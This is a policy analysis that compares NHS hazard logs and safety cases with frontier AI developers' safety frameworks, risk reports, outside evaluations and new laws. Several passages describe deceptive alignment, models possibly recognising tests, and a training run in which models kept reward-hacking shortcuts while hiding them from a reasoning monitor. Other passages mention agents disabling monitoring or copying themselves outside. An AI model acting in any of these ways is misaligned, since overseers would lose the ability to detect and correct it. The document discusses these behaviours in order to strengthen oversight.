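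The criticism that frontier proposals cover only release is partly fair. Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if it no longer held, and the cyber template includes a procedure for revising the case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this. The proposals cover the period before testing in much less detail, when a developer can still remove a hazard instead of guarding against it.

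How much that matters depends on whether design decisions predict behaviour. Engineers understand engines well enough to predict the effect of a thicker blade. AI developers often cannot say what a change in training will do until they test the result, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. For a similar reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes rather than whether the developer followed a good process. A developer needs both records of its decisions and test results, because tests miss some problems and good intentions in training do not guarantee the intended behaviour.

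### Weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues apply their alternative to two dangers. The first is CBRN capability, a model's ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They first trace this capability to the training data, from which the model learned about these subjects. The developer should first try to remove the hazard, but the data is too vast for anyone to remove every relevant passage.

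The next step is to reduce the risk. The developer could use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. This would teach the model, imperfectly, to refuse dangerous requests. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer could add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Somebody then has to accept the residual risk and the side effects of training, such as a model that flatters its users because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

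In an inability argument, the developer asks whether the finished model can help make a weapon. Under a risk management approach, the developer has to explain where that ability came from, what was done at each stage to reduce the risk, and who accepted the risk that remained. A hospital manages the risk of an insulin overdose in the same way when it separates the doses on the screen, adds a second check and makes a named person responsible for the remaining risk.

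However, the example is much less detailed than an NHS hazard log. It has no scores, no criteria for stopping and no evidence that the controls work. Both controls also depend on training the same model to refuse, so one clever phrasing might defeat both. Feakins and colleagues mention further guardrails but do not work through them.

The second danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing because it is waiting for an opportunity to pursue other aims. Feakins and colleagues admit that this hazard is less clearly defined. They place it beside CBRN capability in a diagram whose top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophe. Under each danger, the argument divides into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence attached to each.

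As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Deliberative alignment cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and the developer could treat the rest as residual risk. The comparison with ordinary hazards is strained here. A second prescriber who catches 95% of wrong doses does not make the remaining ones harder to catch. But a model that deceives its testers might behave well because it has recognised the test, so a fall in the measured rate could mean less scheming or better concealment. Spreading the controls across the model's life helps only if some of them do not depend on how the model behaves in tests.

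Feakins and colleagues also ask which harms should be recorded. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes. A model that has learned the wrong goal could cause small harms for years before it caused a large one, and under that definition nobody would have to record the problem until a catastrophe was foreseeable. Hospitals log near misses so that they can act before a patient dies.

### A safety argument for the whole system

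In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York had already proposed a way to connect a model's capabilities with its uses. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it links technical claims to claims about people and organisations, and grounded because it keeps established practices such as starting from hazards.

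The overall case has separate arguments for ethics, the system in use, models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. A hospital's case for an AI scribe could therefore draw on the developer's argument about the language model and add its own argument about using the scribe on the ward. For the general-purpose part, the York researchers adapted the scheme of Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls have reduced the risk. The researchers accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting.

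One of their examples shows the benefit of starting from a hazard. A team was training an AI system to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can cause dangerous blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, so the team compared how often the system and clinicians made large changes in the same cases.

| Who chose the dose | Cases with a large change | Share of 2,160 cases |
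|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| AI system as first trained | 756 | 35% |
| AI system after retraining | 170 | 8% |

The team retrained the system with a penalty for large dose changes and added the previous dose to its inputs. It still made large changes nearly three times as often as clinicians, but everyone could see the remaining risk. This depended on knowing exactly which behaviour was dangerous and having records of what clinicians did. A frontier developer can sometimes find an equivalent measure, such as how often a model answers questions about nerve agents, but for most of a model's uses nobody has defined which behaviour is dangerous.

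### Where assurance might go wrong

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on experience with aircraft and nuclear systems to reach a harsher judgement. They name three ways AI assurance can fail: addressing the wrong risks, using techniques too weak to address the right ones, and explaining the results badly to the public.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight steps in traditional safety engineering. Engineers describe the environment, say what the system must do there, analyse the hazards and write safety requirements. They check that these requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, and verify that what they built meets the specification. Finally, they bring this work together in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. They attribute the accidents to failures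 in the earlier check of the requirements against the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger the flight control software. The breast screening software failed in a similar way, because it did what its designers had asked but nobody had settled what "70" meant.

The developer of a general-purpose model does not know the environment in which the model will be used, so it can hardly carry out the first five steps. The companies that build products on the model have to do them. The next two steps are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. That leaves mostly external testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives very low confidence. Aviation engineers aim for failure rates such as one in a billion hours, which are far too low for anyone to confirm by testing.

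The company and national frameworks they examined also relied on adjusting the model to make it safer, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They would put a separate, simpler and well-tested component around the model to check its behaviour. The criticism also applies to Feakins and colleagues' CBRN example, where both named controls are forms of training.

Bloomfield and Rushby would also widen the range of risks considered, since a minor harm may become intolerable when a widely used model repeats it on a vast scale. They recommend examining representative uses in detail as well as imagined worst cases. This seems a workable compromise for a developer that cannot foresee every use, though someone would have to choose the representative uses, and an unexpected use could still cause harm.

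### The objection that the conclusion comes first

Some AI researchers object to safety cases for a different reason. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts that developers asked for safety cases will write bad ones, and that people whose job is to argue that a model is safe will be less inclined to look for evidence that it is not. Greenblatt also doubts that anyone outside the company would take strong action in response to a poor safety case.

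Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports that gather the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk and discuss the biggest problems with the company's own practices. A risk report has no required conclusion, so its writers can find that the risk is high without having failed at their task. Greenblatt would still include a safety case in the report, along with criticism of it, and wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing one.

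*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may look harmless, but if the version without safeguards answers them well, anyone who gets around the safeguards can get those answers. The researchers found that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

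They see safety cases as part of the problem. Feakins and colleagues quote their remark that, under a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard, evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case". On that reading, a developer could choose whichever results supported its argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because the Ministry has extensive requirements for managing equipment throughout its life and no safety engineer thinks evaluation ends at release.

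They are right about what the method requires, but the Ministry of Defence is an awkward example. The Nimrod had a safety case under the Ministry's own regime, and it fell far short of those requirements.

### Paper safety and the live hazard record

Haddon-Cave published the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, but it still missed the key dangers. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

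In a later speech, Haddon-Cave said the culture of paper safety extended across military safety cases, not just the Nimrod's. He criticised the assumption from the outset that a system was safe, which Greenblatt also fears in AI companies, and documents that were long and obscure. He also criticised auditors for checking whether staff had followed the process rather than whether the reasoning was sound.

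Haddon-Cave meant his "Risk Cases" to differ from safety cases in substance as well as name. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of his review, lists the principles he proposed, which include keeping the case short and writing it in-house. He said in a speech to the *Piper 25* conference that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

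Clymer and colleagues adapted Haddon-Cave's idea of a risk case. They propose that independent experts write one against the developer's safety case, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They are right about the history, but the objection is weak because Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop structured safety cases, also recommend counter-cases as a defence against confirmation bias.

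Feakins and colleagues put more weight on a different defence. They argue that a safety case avoids paper safety when it grows out of risk management throughout development. Suppose engineers record in the second month of a project that the training data contains detailed work on nerve agents, along with what they removed and what they could not. Ten months later, whoever writes the safety case will find it hard to ignore that entry, which was written before anyone needed a particular conclusion.

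This is a good answer to Greenblatt, but a list of hazards does not protect anyone by itself. The Nimrod kept flying although many of the risks in its safety case had not been properly mitigated. The NHS is a broader test because its standards require a hazard log, yet participants in the 2018 study described copied hazards and scores worked out backwards. People can fill in a hazard log just to satisfy a requirement as easily as they can write an argument for the same purpose.

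Feakins and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results and reports on their models. But a test result becomes part of a hazard log only when someone takes responsibility for the problem, decides what to do about it and checks on it later.

There is some evidence that people can write a safety case without assuming from the start that the system is safe. One hospital team in the Safer Clinical Systems programme concluded that its own pathway was unacceptably unreliable. But that team had volunteered and had no product waiting for release. An AI company usually has a launch date, and its engineers may find it harder to record a hazard that could delay the launch.

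A reviewer can check whether a company uses its hazard record to manage hazards by looking at the record's history. Some entries should have led the company to change the training data or delay a release, or been reopened after an incident. If every entry has the same author and was closed in the week before launch, the reviewer has reason to suspect that the company wrote the record only for the safety case.

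## What frontier developers publish, who approves it and what the law requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their internal risk records private, so outsiders have to judge their safety work largely from what they publish. Each has a safety framework and usually releases a major new model with a system card or model card that describes the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess its models together, including some it has not released.

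The frameworks change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version since February. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April. According to the newsletter summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version added lower capability levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the threshold.

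### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part is the closest to a safety case, because it sets out its argument as eight numbered claims.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
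|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | A model has severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
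| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model | Low |

The third claim matters most, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were secretly misaligned in everything it did. The argument therefore depends heavily on no such model existing. Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that none exists: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them into "very unlikely".

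Combining weaker evidence in this way is reasonable if the kinds of evidence would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of being secretly misaligned, and that a test passes 90% of sound models and 30% of misaligned ones. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 8%. If it also passes a second, independent test with the same pass rates, the chance falls to about 3%. But if the two tests always give the same result, the chance stays at about 8% after the second pass.

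Anthropic lists four limitations. One, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, affects this step directly. A model that recognised tests could pass the current alignment assessment, and earlier models might have passed theirs for the same reason. The other three are that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

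The seventh claim makes explicit the assumption of completeness, which is only implicit in the NHS argument, so a reader can at least check that part of the report for a missing threat.

Anthropic rates the remaining risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Their disagreement is a healthier sign than teams working backwards from a rating already in mind, but it also shows that the eight claims did not determine the rating.

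Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model called the section candid but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full when it could have published a summary. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worthwhile with more time. A model built by Anthropic is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but these criticisms are specific enough for a human reviewer to follow up.

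### Eleven months without the biological filters

The most serious failure in the report concerns biological weapons. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs meant to block answers that could help someone make such a weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with checks that would not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

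The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. Nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed the problem, because this traffic was not logged. The failure resembles the errors in QRISK2 and breast screening, which also produced nothing for anyone to report.

Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence that nobody exploited the gap, provided the model's search did not miss much. It is weak evidence about other gaps, and Anthropic itself concluded that similar unknown problems were now more likely.

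The February report did not include these platforms as a source of risk. In NHS terms, the hazard log was missing an entry and nobody had verified that the control worked everywhere. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". Few organisations publish a correction like this, and an NHS hospital that found the same kind of gap would have no duty to tell the public.

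Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) says it made the change to track the danger more accurately, and the old wording was vague. But NHS teams have to set their criteria before scoring, so that they cannot move a threshold to suit a result. Readers could judge whether Anthropic did this if it published its models' results against both wordings.

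### Who decides on a release

The three companies differ in who makes the decision and in how much outsiders can check.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy in force until February 2026 | The chief executive or a delegate, under the April 2025 framework | A corporate governance body |
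| Who accepts the residual risk | The same two office-holders, by implication | The chief executive or a delegate, expressly | The body, with no individual specified |
| Outside review | METR, with employee-like access since October 2026, and others | Four assessors, under agreements signed in November 2026 | METR's pilot in early 2026; outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
| What leads to a new version | Periodic Risk Reports, with updates on individual models in between | A new model, new tests or a new product built on the model | A new or improved model, or updated tests |
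| What business customers can read | System card and Risk Report | System card with a log of changes | Model card and, for some models, a framework report |

OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to the NHS rule that top management accepts residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's arrangement had a similar pair of roles, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed before release. The Trust's members own no shares in the company and help choose its board. According to the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to the company's governance body. The public cannot tell from a committee's approval which person would answer for a mistake.

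All of these people work for the developer or sit on its board. In that respect they resemble NHS Clinical Safety Officers and chief executives, except that a Clinical Safety Officer can also lose their professional registration.

The companies also make decisions before release. Anthropic's Risk Report describes a review before staff start using a new model internally, which matters because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them. If it follows through, it will partly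 answer Feakins and colleagues' complaint that frontier safety arguments begin only when a model is finished.

### What outside reviewers have been able to see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, on very different terms. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of the February Risk Report on automated research and judged that the evidence in it did not support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of later evidence such as its own tests of the model, so a review that checked only the conclusion would have missed these problems.

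Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one Anthropic employee and had ten working days' access to the model. METR was not paid. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR signed off on the final text. The following month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's publication check.

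By then, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's. The first results came out in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer register improvements. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on one test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

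In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had greater access, but readers did not see more evidence. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it described some of what was missing. A reader who doubts METR's conclusion still cannot check most of the reasoning behind it and has to trust the evaluators, much as a GP practice has to trust the assessors when it relies on a national team's assessment.

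Neither of METR's reviews of the August report covered the section on biological weapons, where the filter failure appeared. Since April the Trust has had the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, but it had not requested one when the August report came out.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo is placing six people in the company for four months to test specific claims. Two of these claims are that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot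 publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both could be right, because the Accord commits companies to less than Altman pledged.

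Google took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a METR pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might cause harm by operating outside their developers' control. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, adds that evaluators tested internal models and could read the models' written reasoning. Companies could withhold non-public evidence from the public report but could not edit the report's text. Of the arrangements described here, this pilot gave evaluators the most control over what they wrote, although it lasted only a month.

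Another weakness is that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, although it accepts that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. None of the agreements described here lets an evaluator stop a release.

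### What customers receive

A company that builds an ambient scribe on one of these models can read the same public documents as anyone else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, covers known limitations, safeguards and safety performance, and says that Google may update the card from time to time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) includes a dated log of changes. Within a month of release, OpenAI had added results from updated alignment tests and an appendix on a new product built on the model. Such a log helps a scribe manufacturer decide whether to repeat its own tests, but the log records changes to the document and may not record every change to the model.

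Safeguards differ between customers. Anthropic released version 5.1 of its top model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted customers. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. A developer's safety argument therefore has to cover each form of access separately, because testing the restricted version shows little about what a vetted customer could do.

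These documents focus on severe harm, and even for that their estimates are rough. In its framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. The manufacturer of an AI scribe still has to find out for itself how often the model leaves an allergy out of a clinical note.

### What the law requires

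Three sets of rules apply to frontier developers now or will soon: the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU chapter is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code. Signing gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act, which apply to the most capable models whether or not their developers sign.

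| | EU Code, safety chapter | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required documents | A safety framework, and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office | A published framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A published framework |
| Responsible person | Responsibilities assigned across the company's levels of management | None specified | Designated senior staff, in the bill as legislators first passed it in 2025 |
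| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | European Commission, through the AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General, with a new oversight office |
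| Status in December 2026 | Commission able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU Code has the most requirements for how a developer organises its safety work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has headings much like the Code's. Its sections cover who is responsible for each risk, what resources they get, when independent assessors take part and when the developer must update a model report. Developers send their model reports to the AI Office, so a regulator receives the safety argument itself, whereas no NHS body routinely receives a hospital's safety case.

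SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, according to another National Law Review article. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the state will publish anonymised summaries of safety incidents from 2027. The public will learn what kinds of incident occur, but not necessarily which company had them. The California Legislature also required large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers or breaches of the law.

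SB 53's most important provision may be that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out. The safety cases Wilkinson described were also binding, but a regulator had to accept them first. Under SB 53 nobody has to approve the framework, and a developer can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes and explains the change. The threat of fines could also lead developers to make vaguer promises.

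SB 53's maximum fine is small for the companies that have its heavier duties. These developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The AI Act's maximum is at least fifteen times as large a share of revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. Neither the Attorney General nor the Commission appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026.

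In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes stronger laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these proposals voluntarily. That deserves some credit, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when competition gets harder.

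### Whether companies follow their own rules

No study appears to have audited compliance among frontier developers as Oskrochi and colleagues did in the NHS. METR's pilot surveyed 349 technical staff and tested models from four companies, but it measured risk rather than compliance. The evidence on compliance comes mostly from companies' admissions and individual complaints.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. The argument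 may well be right, but the change also shows how easily a company that writes its own rules can relax a deadline it has missed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave staff more ways to report possible breaches.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent breach of promises it had made to the US government and at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It published a model card later that month. The promises were voluntary, so the delay had no legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer can now be fined for releasing a new frontier model without the required report.

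The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, and the group argued that this required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

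## NHS practices that would transfer to frontier safety cases

During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's framework was public, but outsiders could not see who had decided that the model did not need the extra safeguards, or on what evidence. An NHS hospital is supposed to record such decisions in its hazard log. The log and five other NHS practices would suit frontier developers, although hospitals without the staff or the incentive to follow these practices have often followed them poorly.

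### A hazard log with a named owner for each entry

Both NHS standards require a hazard log, and the Clinical Safety Officer approves every version. Frontier developers publish less detailed breakdowns of risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A hazard log would list specific ways the model could cause harm in each of these areas, with one person responsible for each entry. Developers may keep such logs privately, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

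A developer would open the hazard log before training began, and each hazard's owner would need the authority to pay for a control or delay a release. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a guide for military projects, adds a useful rule that staff should not delete hazards from the log. If a team closed an entry about nerve agent research in the training data, the entry and the reason for closing it would stay visible, and a later team could reopen it.

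The developer should also define each column with worked examples. Safehand notes that NHS guidance defines an existing control as a measure already in place that will stay in place once the system is live. Organisations still fill in that column inconsistently, which suggests that a one-line definition is not enough.

The NHS standards gave engineers and clinicians a common language, but some logs contained copied hazards, and few of the entries White examined listed any harm to a patient.

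Some AI dangers may be too vaguely defined to log. "Loss of control" appears in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of the term. An entry called "loss of control" would be no more useful than one called "server failure". A developer could instead log detectable events, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring or copying the model to an outside computer.

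### Acceptance criteria set before the tests

Before it scores any hazards, an NHS organisation must write down which risk scores it will accept. AI companies' frameworks also contain thresholds, but the companies can revise them between models. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company published its framework in May 2024 and updated it in February 2025 and again that September, two months before the report. Frameworks should improve, and a revision is not a sign of bad faith, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed a threshold because it disliked a result.

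Before its final tests, a developer could file a dated plan with a regulator or an outside evaluator. The plan would state each test, the result that would block release, and how hard the testers must try to bring out the model's abilities. Fixed criteria go out of date, and a dangerous model could pass an obsolete test. Anthropic's clearest tests of automated research, for example, had already stopped registering improvements. The developer should therefore be free to tighten a criterion at any time, but should need the outside body's agreement to relax one.

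Some NHS teams worked backwards from a rating they already had in mind, even though the thresholds were fixed. AI developers could make this harder by tying their criteria to measured results, since they can run the same test thousands of times, while a hospital may have only three incidents to judge from.

Industry-wide criteria would be even harder to bend. Feakins and colleagues point out that car makers can follow the integrity levels in an international standard, ISO 26262. In such schemes, a risk assessment determines how much risk reduction is required. AI companies' capability thresholds look similar to integrity levels, but each company writes its own. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for individual hazards, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels.

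### Checking that a control works and creates no new hazard

DCB0129 requires manufacturers to verify that each control works and to check whether it creates new hazards. A mistake at Google shows why AI developers need both checks.

During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it can learn to take shortcuts, such as rewriting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts much less but kept taking them.

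Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's longer safety report. In a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

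Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. A monitor that read only the reasoning would then miss about four times as many shortcuts, while the problem would appear to be going away if judged by a count of suspicious words. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports other research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

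The entry might look like this in NHS hazard log format. The measurements and the rule against penalising the reasoning come from Google, and the rest is illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number | 27 |
| Hazard name | Undetected shortcuts |
| Description | The model takes shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning, so the monitor passes faulty work and people rely on it |
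| Potential impact | Customers run software that nobody has properly tested; agents break into outside systems before staff notice |
| Possible causes | A penalty for shortcuts reaches the written reasoning through a wrong setting |
| Existing controls | A rule against penalising the reasoning; a monitor that reads the reasoning |
| Unmodified risk rating | Unacceptable: 36.4% of shortcuts are silent, and the limit set in advance is 15% |
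| Proposed mitigations | Block any training run whose penalty can reach the reasoning; inspect solutions directly; add a detector that reads the model's internal activity |
| Modified risk rating | Not yet known |
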